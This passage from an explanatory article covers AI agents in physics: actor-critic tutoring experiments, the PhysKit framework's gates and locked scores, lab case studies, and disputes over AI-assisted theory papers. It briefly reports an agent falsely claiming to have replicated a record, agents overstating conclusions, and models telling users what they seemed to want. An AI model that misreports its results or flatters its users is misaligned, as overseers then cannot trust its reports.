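The group varied the tone of the Critic's comments. An adversarial Critic challenged every claim, a strict one flagged each error precisely, a pedagogical one asked leading questions, and a lenient one praised what was right and made gentle suggestions. A fifth version had no instructions about tone. The Actor had one of 12 personas, such as an expert who checks every step or a student who relies on physical intuition. The group ran each combination five times on each problem, for a total of 900 runs for each pairing of Actor and Critic.

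### How a run works

The paper gives the rules of the exchange but prints no dialogue. A made-up attempt at the lifetime problem shows how the rules work. The correct answer is

*τ* = 8π*M* / (*μ*² √(1 − 4*m*²/*M*²)),

where *M* is the mass of the heavy particle, *m* is the mass of each light one, and *μ* is the strength of the interaction. Suppose the Actor forgets that the two light particles are identical. It then counts every outcome of the decay twice, and its lifetime is half the correct one.

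The Critic has the correct solution but is not allowed to reveal it. A pedagogical Critic might ask how many distinct outcomes the decay has, while a lenient one might praise the set-up and suggest another look at the counting. The Judge gives up to 50 marks for correctness and up to 10 each for rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency. To pass, the attempt needs at least 80 marks in total, including at least 40 for correctness, and a final answer equivalent to the reference. The missing factor of two makes the final answer wrong, so the attempt fails however good the rest is. The Actor reads the comments and tries again.

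A units check doesn't catch this error, because a factor of two has no units. The wrong formula also correctly gives an infinite lifetime when *M* falls to 2*m*, because the decay then has no energy to spare. The Critic can tell that something is wrong by looking at the solution, but a physicist working on a new problem would have to think of checking the counting.

### Which pairings gained

The table shows the percentage of runs in which at least one attempt passed. The same Judge, a model called QwQ-32B, marked all of them.

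| Actor | Critic | Propagator | Lifetime | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | The same model | 64.7% | 90.7% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | The 70-billion version | 69.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% |

Last attempts scored higher than first attempts in all three pairings. The larger DeepSeek model averaged 67.3 marks on its first attempt and 80.7 on its last. The smaller one gained almost the same amount and averaged 76.6 on its last.

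The gains depended on how hard the problem was for the Actor. Easy problems often needed no criticism because the first attempt passed. For harder ones, Niarchos and colleagues calculated how much the next round of comments changed an attempt's marks on average, depending on the marks it already had. On the string-theory problem, which was the hardest, the average change fell to zero at about 63 marks for both DeepSeek models. On the easier lifetime problem, the smaller model stopped improving at about the same level, while the larger one kept improving.

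Tone had a reliable effect on Haiku but on neither DeepSeek model. On the two easier problems, Haiku's average marks were higher with pedagogical, lenient or neutral comments than with strict or adversarial ones. The differences in marks were statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009), but those in pass rates were not. The personas made no measurable difference to the larger DeepSeek model, whose average marks ranged from 69.4 to 74.1 across the 12 personas. They had no consistent effect on the other two Actors.

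Niarchos and colleagues suggest that tone matters when comments help the Actor improve steadily. Haiku improved this way, whereas some DeepSeek runs passed immediately, some passed after criticism, and others never passed. They also suggest that pairing a light Actor with a stronger Critic may contribute to the effect. But the smaller DeepSeek model also had a much larger Critic and showed no reliable effect, so a stronger Critic can't be the whole explanation. The Haiku runs also used a different family of models and allowed one more attempt.

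### How much of the gain came from criticism

SCALAR compares the first and last attempts in the same dialogue. It has no control in which the Actor gets the same number of attempts and the same Judge but no Critic, so the improvement may partly reflect the extra attempts. If an Actor had a 30% chance of passing each time and its attempts were independent, it would pass at least once in four attempts 76% of the time without any criticism. The Judge would end the run at the first pass, which also raises the average mark for last attempts.

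The Judges also disagreed. Sonnet passed only about 1% of Haiku's runs on the string-theory problem, while QwQ passed 31% of the same runs, even though both had the reference solution. Niarchos and colleagues reviewed unusual cases by hand and found QwQ's marks broadly reasonable, but the difference shows that a model can misjudge an answer even when it has the correct one.

All the Actors were weak by the standards of late 2026, and the textbook solutions may have been in their training data. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the much harder problems in TheoPhysEval at the first attempt. The results may therefore be better evidence of how models respond to comments than of how much a physicist would gain by criticising the best agents.

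### Advice for a human critic

Niarchos and colleagues recommend that physicists continue the conversation after a wrong answer and not rely on instructions such as "be an expert theorist". They advise keeping the parts that are right and asking for a specific missing check, such as a limit, a symmetry or a factor of two. The physicist can make stricter demands later.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that personas help and no reason to think that harsh criticism works best. But the group varied the tone of the comments, not how specific they were, so the advice to ask for particular checks rests on general experience. The dead ends near 63 marks suggest that if two or three rounds of comments bring no progress, a supervisor will probably gain more from a different method or a fresh start than from another round, as Nguyen found after 33 sessions on an unsuitable design.

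SCALAR's main limitation is that the Critic always had the answer. Niarchos and colleagues describe the arrangement as closer to supervised tutoring than to autonomous discovery. A critic without the answer will sometimes object to correct work, and the Actor may then abandon it. SCALAR can't measure this harm. This is a risk with some agents, since Claude Opus 4.5 tended to give Schwartz the answer he seemed to want.

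For open problems, Niarchos and colleagues propose that the physicist become the Critic and that external validation replace the Judge. The 50 marks for correctness would not make sense without a reference solution, but the other five kinds of marks, for rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency, still would.

### The ten principles behind PhysKit

Reed and colleagues built many of their checks into PhysKit, the framework that they use in their laboratory. It starts from ten principles in three groups:

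- Scientific norms: report results honestly, including negative ones; verify each important step; and divide the work into steps whose sources can be traced.
- Use of agents: explain tasks and their purpose clearly; keep the agent's context small; let it work alone within safe limits; revise the framework as experience grows; and use time, computing and equipment carefully.
- Knowledge of the field: base every step on the relevant physics, including units, scales and symmetries; and use procedures suited to real experiments, such as calibration and tests for drift.

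PhysKit turns these into 26 "skills". A skill is a file of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with programs attached. Some skills call others. For example, the skill for deriving a formula calls the one for verification, which begins by checking the units.

### Instructions and programmed gates

An agent can misread an instruction, forget it in a long session or find a reason why it doesn't apply. PhysKit therefore uses programs called gates to enforce rules that can be stated exactly. The gate that rejects unapproved instrument settings also rejects any proposal that leaves out a required setting, instead of filling in a default value.

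Another program runs automatically when the agent records a new best result. It makes sure the record correctly states how the agent verified the result, and it stops a refuted result from becoming the current best. This safeguard is weaker than a limit on an instrument setting, because the verification may itself be a model's review.

Locking the scoring program stops the agent from changing the standard, but a person still has to choose a score that reflects the laboratory's goals. Two of Reed and colleagues' six case studies show how difficult this can be.

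### Setting up a spectrometer

In one case, an agent set up a spectrometer that measures the frequency at which hydrogen nuclei in water respond to a magnetic field. The sample was less than a billionth of a litre, and the sensor was a diamond with defects whose glow depends on the field. People gave the agent the order of the eight setup steps, the safety limits and basic facts about the apparatus. The agent had to find the magnetic field, the resonance frequencies, and the length, strength and timing of the pulses.

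The score rewarded precision per unit of time:

score = 1/(*σ*√*T*), with *σ* = max(*e*, *s*)/√*n*.

Each experiment lasted *T* hours and consisted of *n* blocks of data. The expected uncertainty of the frequency from one block is *e*, and *s* is how much the frequencies varied between blocks. Using the larger of *e* and *s* prevents the agent from gaining by ignoring drift or by getting a few blocks that happen to agree. Dividing by √*n* prevents it from gaining by cutting the same data into more blocks. At the final settings, *e* averaged 3.0 hertz and *s* averaged 4.5 hertz, so the drift counted against the agent.

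The agent detected the hydrogen signal after 61 minutes and made its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours. Reed and colleagues estimate that setting up the same apparatus by hand takes an expert about ten hours of close attention. The campaign ran unattended for 20.8 hours and included 151 experiments. In the best ten-minute run, the agent measured a frequency of 891.8 kilohertz with an uncertainty of 0.97 hertz.

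An independent audit then recalculated all 34 scores from the raw data and confirmed this figure, but rejected the agent's claim to have replicated its record. The agent's ten experiments at the same settings gave uncertainties from 0.97 to 2.1 hertz, with a median of 1.47. Reed and colleagues therefore report the median as well as the best result.

The audit also found that the agent had stopped increasing the time between certain pulses while the score was still rising. The agent had declared its search complete after 17 hours of a 36-hour budget. A physicist following the results might have noticed the trend in time to continue the search.

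### A pulse sequence that scored too well

In another case, the agent searched for a better sequence of pulses to control a group of interacting spins. Spins that start in step gradually fall out of step because they affect one another and experience slightly different local fields. A good pulse sequence cancels most of these effects. Using a simulated chain of three spins, the agent tried to beat yxx48, a sequence that researchers had found with machine learning.

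The score was −ln(1 − *F*), where *F* measures how closely the sequence returns the spins to their starting state. Each extra point means the remaining error, 1 − *F*, is about 2.7 times smaller. Because a sequence could score well and still perform badly in other situations, every promising candidate also went through 23 tests with different interaction strengths, pulse errors and other conditions.

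After about three hours, the agent was stuck at 15.77. A person told it to consult the literature, and it soon reached 17.96, the largest single gain of the campaign. Three experiments later it found a sequence called B1, which scored only 16.17 but beat yxx48 in all 23 tests.

Another 25 experiments brought no further progress. The agent reported that the remaining difficulty was mathematical, so Reed and colleagues had it write a summary of the problem for a separate reasoning model. An hour later that model produced *W*_rev, which scored highest of all. The agent warned that *W*_rev beat B1 in only two of the 23 tests.

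Reed and colleagues then tried a condition that the score did not include, a random local field at each spin:

| Sequence | Score | Remaining error compared with yxx48 | With random local fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| yxx48 | about 12.9 | 1 | Benchmark |
| B1 | 16.17 | about 27 times smaller | Better than yxx48 at every strength tested |
| *W*_rev | 19.49 | 753 times smaller | Worse than yxx48 even with fairly weak fields |

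A laboratory that relied on the locked score alone would have chosen *W*_rev. The score no longer predicted well which sequence would work in a real material, even though nobody had tampered with it. B1's advantage has so far been shown only in simulations, and the group is still planning an experiment.

### Which errors the checks stopped

Reed and colleagues explain what PhysKit's gates block, but the errors they recount in detail came to light mostly through further tests, audits and people:

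| Problem | What dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The agent claimed to have replicated its best frequency measurement | The audit after the campaign |
| *W*_rev had the best score but did worse than B1 in most conditions | The 23 further tests |
| Five models of a light-emitting defect set new best scores but predicted unseen data worse | Tests on data that the agent had left out of the fit |
| The search for pulse sequences stalled | A person told the agent to read the literature |
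| The agent twice misunderstood the physics while designing a microwave device | People corrected it against the literature |

Judging from the table, automatic checks seem to have worked well when somebody had foreseen the kind of failure and written a test for it, while people were needed when the agent's understanding was wrong or it had run out of ideas. The most complex case, reconstructing the states of 2,178 tiny magnets from a blurred image, took about a dozen campaigns and interactive sessions over two months, with frequent discussion between people and agents.

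Reed and colleagues say that, in their experience, PhysKit saves time on redirecting agents and correcting their work, but they leave a quantitative assessment to future work. All six cases produced something useful, but the group chose them from its own projects and used several models and versions of PhysKit, so the cases can't show how much the framework contributed. A stronger test would be to run the same model on the same task with and without the gates and count the errors in the results.

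Reed and colleagues found that detailed checking by people was still essential in all six cases, and that it generally replaced the technical work as the step that limited progress. Grosso and colleagues similarly note that in data analysis, checking a complex program written by an agent can be as hard as writing it by hand.

### Get Physics Done

Get Physics Done is a free system for theoretical physics that runs inside Claude Code or Codex. According to Halverson, one of its builders, it first states the problem and its assumptions, then divides the work into phases for specialist agents. A verification stage checks the units of the results and their agreement with known limits and symmetries. The system also keeps notation consistent between phases and checks citations using INSPIRE, a database of particle-physics papers.

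These measures address common faults in long derivations, including invented references. They could still miss the factor of two in the lifetime example, or a wrong convention that the agent used throughout. Halverson reports no comparison of results with and without the verification stage, and he works with the company that develops the system.

### A workflow for quantum experiments

Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, used a three-stage workflow to explain measurements of light-emitting defects in crystals. A physicist writes one document about the experiment. The agent then

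1. reads the literature and plans which models to compare,
2. writes the programs it will need, and
3. carries out the analysis in phases.

Between phases, the agent has to confirm that the required output exists, that the calculations have converged and that the log contains no errors. Unlike PhysKit's limits on instrument settings, this check is a skill that the agent carries out itself. The physicists can inspect or change the plan and the programs before the analysis begins.

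In one experiment, the group had measured how quickly light from a diamond cavity faded under 110 conditions. They knew of one bright defect and suspected a second. The agent fitted all 110 measurements together and found more statistical support for models with three or four defects than for a model with two. But it rejected the larger models because the extra defects would have had lifetimes too short for the detector to resolve, given the response time in the physicists' document. The two-defect model agreed with the group's earlier analysis and described the weaker defect in more detail.

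Kleidermacher and colleagues report no run without the workflow, so its benefit is unknown. They did test the agent's consistency by having it write 30 plans from the same document and measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The average ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, depending on the experiment, the model and the part of the plan. When they instead repeated the analysis 35 times from one plan, the middle half of the values for each fitted quantity spanned less than 2% of the median. These repeats also shared the same programs, so they could all contain the same mistake. The results suggest that a physicist with limited time should look closely at the plan, where most of the variation arises.

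An agent's conclusions also need checking. In an experiment with about ten defects, the agent tested whether their frequencies wandered randomly over time. The fits got worse when it included this effect, so the agent concluded that the data definitely did not require it. But only the simplest version of the test, with three defects, had converged, because computing power was limited. The physicists had reason to expect the effect from earlier experiments and judged that the agent had claimed more than its evidence supported.

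## Quantum theory and gravity papers that no experiment can yet check

Kleidermacher and colleagues could overrule their agent partly because of earlier experimental results. Physicists working on the foundations of quantum theory or quantum gravity rarely have such evidence. They judge a paper by its mathematics, its fit with established theory and the opinions of specialists. Language models contributed to two disputed papers of this kind, one by Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University in 2025 and one by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford in November 2026.

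### Can quantum mechanics be nonlinear?

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes with time. The theory is linear because the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored theories in which it does, and Hsu wanted to know whether such theories can be consistent with relativity.

Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so they divide spacetime into different slices of "now". A relativistic theory must make the same predictions for every slicing. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation describes how the quantum state changes when a slice moves forward in time at a single point. If no light signal can connect two points, *x* and *y*, moving the slice forward at *x* and then at *y* gives the same slice as the reverse order, so it must also give the same state.

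Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, works out what this requires when a state-dependent term *N* joins the ordinary Hamiltonian *H*. With *G* = *H* + *N*, the condition is

*G*(*x*)*G*(*y*) − *G*(*y*)*G*(*x*) + *iħ*[δ_y *N*(*x*) − δ_x *N*(*y*)] = 0.

Here δ_y *N*(*x*) is the change in the extra term at *x* when the slice moves at *y*. Hsu applied the condition to three kinds of theory:

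| What the extra term at *x* depends on | Result |
|---|---|
| The average value of a field at *x* itself (Weinberg's type) | Passes, if microcausality holds |
| Average values at other places at the same moment | Fails |
| Average values at earlier points from which light could have reached *x* (Kaplan and Rajendran's type) | Fails |

Microcausality means that if light cannot travel between two points, operators at those points commute, so their order makes no difference. Hsu argues that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality even if it holds at the start, so the first theory fails too.

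The third result is surprising because Kaplan and Rajendran designed their model so that no influence travels faster than light. In Hsu's calculation, a push at *y* can change average values at points in the past of both *x* and *y*. If those values stay fixed once the slice has passed them, the offending term disappears.

### An idea from GPT-5, checked by other models

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu recommends testing a model on a paper one knows well. He asked several models about a 2014 paper of his own, which found that nonlinear evolution would instantly entangle distant systems. He writes that GPT-5 summarised it perfectly and then proposed using the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation. GPT-5 also wrote the equations that became the core of a new paper.

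In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the theorist Kajuri notes that Hsu gave the model a large hint by telling it to consider the quantum state of the whole field, for which the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation is a natural tool. But Kajuri was impressed by the next step, in which GPT-5 examined what conditions a nonlinear theory must meet to be independent of how spacetime is sliced. This step did not look like a reworking of an earlier argument.

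Hsu then had one model instance generate each step and separate instances verify it, using GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max. According to Kajuri, the models go back and forth until they agree, and agreement suggests that the idea is probably good. The project still went off course at times, and the notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, list a detour into axiomatic field theory under "wild goose chases". The Decoder reports that Hsu compares the models to a brilliant but unreliable genius whose mistakes even experts can miss.

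*Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. According to the podcast notes, a referee prompted the test of Kaplan and Rajendran's model, which Kajuri thinks may be the paper's most important result.

Hsu has described GPT-5's role openly elsewhere, but the physics paper's acknowledgements say that he used the models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. A reader pointed out the discrepancy in a comment on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), a blog post that dismisses the paper as nonsense.

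### Oppenheim's objection

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London first responded with a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He called the paper unnecessary because other physicists had answered its question 35 years earlier. On 7 December 2025 he added a more serious objection and posted a short paper about it.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Hsu's condition detects whether a theory is local, not whether it is nonlinear. In a local theory, the Hamiltonian at each point involves only that point. Both theories that failed outright connect different points. An ordinary linear theory that connects distant points also fails, while Weinberg's nonlinear but local theory passes.

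Yet Weinberg's theory conflicts with relativity, as Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed around 1990. In Oppenheim's example, Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled spins that always point in opposite directions. Bob's Hamiltonian is *λ*⟨*Z*⟩*Z*, where *Z* is the vertical component of his spin and ⟨*Z*⟩ is its average. At first ⟨*Z*⟩ is zero, so nothing happens to his spin. If Alice measures her spin and finds it pointing up, Bob's spin points down and ⟨*Z*⟩ becomes −1, which instantly changes his Hamiltonian.

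To send a message, Alice varies the direction of her measurement. If she measures vertically, Bob's spin points straight up or down and stays there. If she measures at 45° to the vertical, his spin points in one of two opposite tilted directions and then rotates about the vertical. Spins that start in these two directions rotate in opposite directions because their ⟨*Z*⟩ values have opposite signs. After a quarter turn, they lean the same way. By averaging over many pairs, Bob can tell which direction Alice chose, however far away she is.

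Hsu's condition misses this because it compares only smooth movements of the slice. The condition includes neither entangled particles nor a measurement on one of them.

### Which claims are in dispute

Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center in Budapest raised a different objection. He argues in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) that Hsu's central claim is wrong, and proves in a few lines that a local nonlinear theory does satisfy the condition. Hsu had cited his own 2014 result that nonlinear evolution entangles distant systems. Diósi replies that the theory in that paper was nonlocal. In a local theory, each system's Hamiltonian depends only on that system's own averages, so two systems that start out unentangled stay unentangled.

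Diósi accepts that nonlinear theories allow signals faster than light, but he attributes this to measurements on entangled particles. He thinks such a theory can still give the same evolution for every slicing. Oppenheim counts the signals as a violation of relativity. Although the two critics disagree about what compatibility with relativity means, they both conclude that Hsu's condition does not rule out Weinberg's theory.

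In a comment on Oppenheim's blog post, Hsu asked whether Oppenheim thought Kaplan and Rajendran's model escaped the Gisin–Polchinski argument. Hsu pointed out that the model failed the new conditions, which he suggested might be "more powerful than you think". He also defended the question itself, since physicists still propose nonlinear theories and it is hard to prove that none can work. Oppenheim answers in his paper that the model fails both tests. Hsu did not address the objection about local theories in his comment.

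Kajuri found another possible problem, which is that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation may not be well defined. In 1994 Torre and Varadarajan proved that in spacetimes with more than two dimensions, evolution between arbitrary slices generally has no unitary operator on the usual space of quantum states, even for the simplest field. Hsu replied that this result concerns evolution between distant slices, while his condition concerns very small movements of one slice.

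The critics do not dispute the algebra that leads to the condition. They dispute three other things:

- Correctness: Hsu claims that local nonlinear theories violate the condition. Diósi's short proof makes this very hard to defend, and *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treats the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate it as rebutted.
- Relevance: the condition is a poor test for nonlinearity, because it accepts the best-known nonlinear theory. Kajuri still thinks it could help to rule out models with a hidden nonlocality.
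- Novelty: the basic conflict between nonlinearity and relativity was well known, but the condition itself appears to be new.

Oppenheim also tested models as reviewers. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed that the condition tests the wrong property. GPT-5.1 recognised that the paper added nothing new, but Gemini called it a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 agreed with him once he explained the flaw, but this is weak evidence because these models often accepted whatever criticism he showed them.

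This helps explain why the generate-and-verify procedure was not enough. A verifier can confirm that each equation follows from the last without checking whether the final equation answers the original question. The journal's referees did not prevent the mistake either, and the published texts do not show whether Hsu or a model first made the argument that Diósi refutes. But because the disputed claim was precise, other physicists could refute it without an experiment.

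### A quantum theory of gravity built on light cones

Physicists usually quantise gravity by treating it as small ripples on a fixed spacetime. This produces infinities that no finite number of adjustable constants can remove. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) proposes a way to quantise Einstein's theory in the absence of matter without starting from a fixed spacetime.

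The basic region is a causal diamond, which contains every event that can receive a signal from one chosen event and send a signal to a later one. Two light cones form its boundary and meet at a surface called the corner. The construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Einstein's equations restrict the data that a theorist can specify on a surface. Chandrasekaran solves these restrictions on the light cones, which leaves data that can vary freely.
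2. He turns the free data into quantum operators. With no fixed spacetime to provide positions, he locates each quantity relative to the corner.
3. He constructs quantum states for a fixed corner area and extends the construction to states in which the area can vary.
4. He joins neighbouring diamonds by matching their fields where they meet and adding up all the possible quantum states on the shared boundary.

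Chandrasekaran's most striking claim is that gravity removes its own infinities. Gravity focuses light rays, and he finds that this focusing keeps certain quantities finite even when he includes arbitrarily short wavelengths. The usual method expands everything in powers of the gravitational constant *G* first, which can hide the effect. The function 1/(1 + *Gx*) illustrates how. It shrinks to zero as *x* grows, but every term after the first in its expansion, 1 − *Gx* + *G*²*x*² − …, grows without limit.

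He also concludes that a large diamond of bounded size has a finite number of independent quantum states, and that its corner area can take only certain values. He recovers Einstein's equations, with their first quantum correction, at low energies.

Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, reports that the acknowledgements attribute several of the calculations and proofs to months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. Those exchanges used about 400 million tokens, about 11 times as many as Schwartz's C-parameter project. The count measures how much the model read and wrote, but not how closely Chandrasekaran checked its output. He also works for OpenAI, whose executives publicly congratulated him.

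### The black-hole entropy test

One result in the preprint can be compared with an established one. The entropy of a large black hole with horizon area *A* is

*S* = *A*/4*G* + *b* ln(*A*/*G*) + …,

in units where the speed of light and the other constants equal 1. The first term is the famous formula of Bekenstein and Hawking. Ashoke Sen calculated the coefficient *b* of the second term by a standard method that treats time as an imaginary number. Chandrasekaran keeps time real, and obtains the same coefficient for black holes that neither rotate nor carry charge.

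The correction is tiny. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, *A*/4*G* is about 10⁷⁷ and ln(*A*/*G*) is about 179. No astronomer could detect a correction that small, so the comparison is between two calculations.

The agreement is still useful, since a serious error in the low-energy part of the theory would probably have produced a different coefficient. But the logarithm comes from long-wavelength fluctuations of massless fields and does not depend on what happens at the shortest distances. Any theory that reduces to Einstein's at low energies, with the same massless particles, should therefore give Sen's coefficient. Many theories, including wrong ones, can pass this test, although failing it would count heavily against a proposal.

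In a simpler example, the kinetic energy formulas ½*mv*²(1 + *v*²/*c*²) and ½*mv*²(1 + ¾*v*²/*c*²) both reduce to Newton's at low speed, but only the second has the correct first relativistic correction. Physicists can tell them apart by measuring fast electrons, but nobody can yet measure the very short wavelengths and discrete areas that Chandrasekaran's new claims are about.

Sen's coefficient was also public long before the project began, so the comparison was not blind. Nothing suggests that anyone adjusted the calculation to match it, but the evidence would be stronger if the calculation had predicted an unknown number that someone later confirmed.

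### How specialists responded

Huxiu reports that physicists who went through the preprint point by point thought that the hardest steps were missing. Chandrasekaran had either postponed them or assumed what he needed to prove. The critics, whom the article does not name, listed three such steps:

- finding a physically reasonable quantum state;
- proving that the theory has the symmetries of general relativity; and
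- constructing the Hamiltonian needed to recover the classical theory.

The preprint has sections on all three topics, so the disagreement is about whether its arguments are sufficient. On the first topic, Chandrasekaran acknowledges in the abstract that he is making a choice. He extends his fixed-area state by requiring that sums over intermediate states reproduce amplitudes calculated from the classical action, then checks that this choice is consistent with the rest of the construction. The check shows that the choice is admissible, but not that it is the only one.

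A second Huxiu article, *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), reports that some people on social media announced that AI had found a grand unified theory, although the preprint does not try to unify gravity with the other forces. One critic predicted that such false alarms would become more common. The preprint appeared on 25 November 2026, so specialists have had very little time to examine its more than 100 pages.

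Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, doubts that a computer could settle such a question. He says nobody can give you a Lean certificate for the correct theory of quantum gravity. Most of his work is deciding what to do, and he may be 95% finished by the time he can start calculating.

### A proof that Yang–Mills theory exists

A month before Chandrasekaran's preprint, OpenAI announced a result that Lean could check. Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954, underlies the modern description of the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment. But calculations that include very short distances give infinite answers, and nobody had proved that the methods for removing the infinities rest on a consistent mathematical theory.

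One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to prove that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero even though gluons have none. OpenAI's model proved existence for the pure theory, which contains gluons but no quarks, but did not prove the mass gap. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced existence proofs for the full theory of quarks and gluons and for a grand unified theory that would describe the Standard Model at very small scales.

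OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five scientists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the pure theory as a subproblem of the larger result. Lean could determine whether the formal proof was valid, so the committee concentrated on what it proved. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

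In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work. A proof checker would not have detected either problem.

On 10 November the committee released the Lean code and confirmed that it had passed. According to Huxiu, the members admitted they had needed AI to digest it and did not fully understand the proof. On 25 November, after criticism of the delay, they released the rest of OpenAI's material, including a 1,147-page written proof, and marked each item as unassessed.

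People disagree about how important the result is because they wanted different things from it. The proof gives mathematicians a foundation that had been missing for decades, but some critics object to calling it half of the Millennium problem because they read the official description as excluding the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. Physicists already trusted the theory because of collider experiments, and the proof does not change its predictions. Andreas Karch said that the proof merely tidied up for people who are fussy about mathematics and that no physicist cared.

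Yang–Mills theory has three kinds of support: Lean confirms that the theorem follows from its definitions, specialists confirm that the definitions express the intended theory, and experiments show that the theory describes nature. If somebody formalised Chandrasekaran's construction, Lean could confirm that his conclusions follow from his assumptions, and specialists could confirm that the formal version matched his paper. The assumptions about gravity at very short distances would still have no experimental support.

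### Black-hole questions that a computer can help settle

Some questions in quantum gravity have checkable answers because they concern what follows from a given model. According to Huxiu, Anthropic announced on 17 November that Claude had solved two of them.

The first paper concerns a theoretical universe called anti-de Sitter space. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that when such a universe full of hot gas reaches a critical temperature, it suddenly changes into one that contains a black hole. Physicists can also study this change using a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of the space, and ask whether it is sudden there too. They listed the necessary calculations in 2003, but these were so laborious that nobody finished them. Several copies of Claude worked through each step independently, compared their answers and found that the change is sudden.

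The second problem concerns the lightest possible black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Claude used a method from the study of sphere packing in many dimensions to find an exact upper limit on the black hole's mass, and proved that the limit cannot be lowered. Lean checked the proof, and another team can recalculate the first result. A precise question made strong checks possible, as it did for the nine-loop amplitude. However, Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

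To observe quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a collider about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. Built with the same technology, it would have a radius of hundreds of light-years. Physicists have proposed indirect tests, but none has yet produced much. Karch thinks the problem lies with experiments, since there is no shortage of ideas.

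## Whether physicists can keep supervising

Even a good check takes time to carry out, and the main objection to supervised loops is that agents produce work faster than experts can check it. If a project used to take eight weeks of calculation and two weeks of checking, an agent that calculated instantly would let a physicist finish at most five times as many projects. Anyone who produces more has either found a faster way to check or is checking less. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 Schwartz counted 20 sessions running on his computer, each on a different problem with 10 to 20 agents, for a total of 200 to 400 agents.

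### How many more papers there are

Physicists usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews them. Its section for the more mathematical side of particle theory is called hep-th. According to Huxiu, which retells Kagan-Kans's interviews, hep-th received about 30% more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the largest annual rise was 8%.

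An earlier count greatly overstated the growth in submissions. In February, Peter Woit, who writes a physics blog at Columbia University, reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) that submissions had nearly doubled. He had searched by the date of each paper's latest version, so the recent months also included older papers that had just been revised. By original date, January submissions rose 13%, from 544 a year earlier to 617. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang (2026) describes asking Claude Code to verify the first numbers. Claude Code ran the same search and confirmed them within minutes. Chang then noticed the option to search by original date.

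The rise in submissions became much larger later in the year. In *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), Woit found that they were about a third above earlier years over three months, and then up 49% in August.

| Papers | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| hep-th | January 2026 | 13% in a year |
| hep-th | August 2026 | 49% in a year |
| hep-th | January to October 2026 | about 30% in a year |
| All of arXiv | September 2026 | 96% in two years |

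These figures are consistent, because if the rise was 13% until April, a third from May to July and 49% from August to October, the average is about 30%. The last row comes from arXiv's own announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which gives 20,569 submissions for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026, or growth of about 40% a year. It has no separate figure for hep-th, so it makes the 30% plausible but does not confirm it. Other subjects have grown much faster. Submissions on artificial intelligence rose more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

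It is harder to say how many of the extra papers exist because of AI. Woit saw few in hep-th that openly relied on it. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder commented on his first post that arXiv's changing rules and the growing number of scientists, especially in China, also affect the totals. Woit replied that such trends act over longer periods, and they are unlikely to explain a jump from 13% to 49% within a year.

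Physicists also disagree about the quality of these papers. Kevin Zhou, who skims every paper in his small area of particle physics, wrote under Woit's post that poor AI-written papers there rose from one a month to one a week during 2025. He said they explained coherently why a new idea mattered but lacked the logic in the middle that should have justified it. Huxiu reports that in the autumn Schwartz thought many of the new papers were badly written but the science was probably fairly solid. The two men were describing different papers from different months, and nobody seems to have checked a random sample. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the situation to an endless buffet, where even excellent food is no use once you are full.

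### What arXiv and the journals have done

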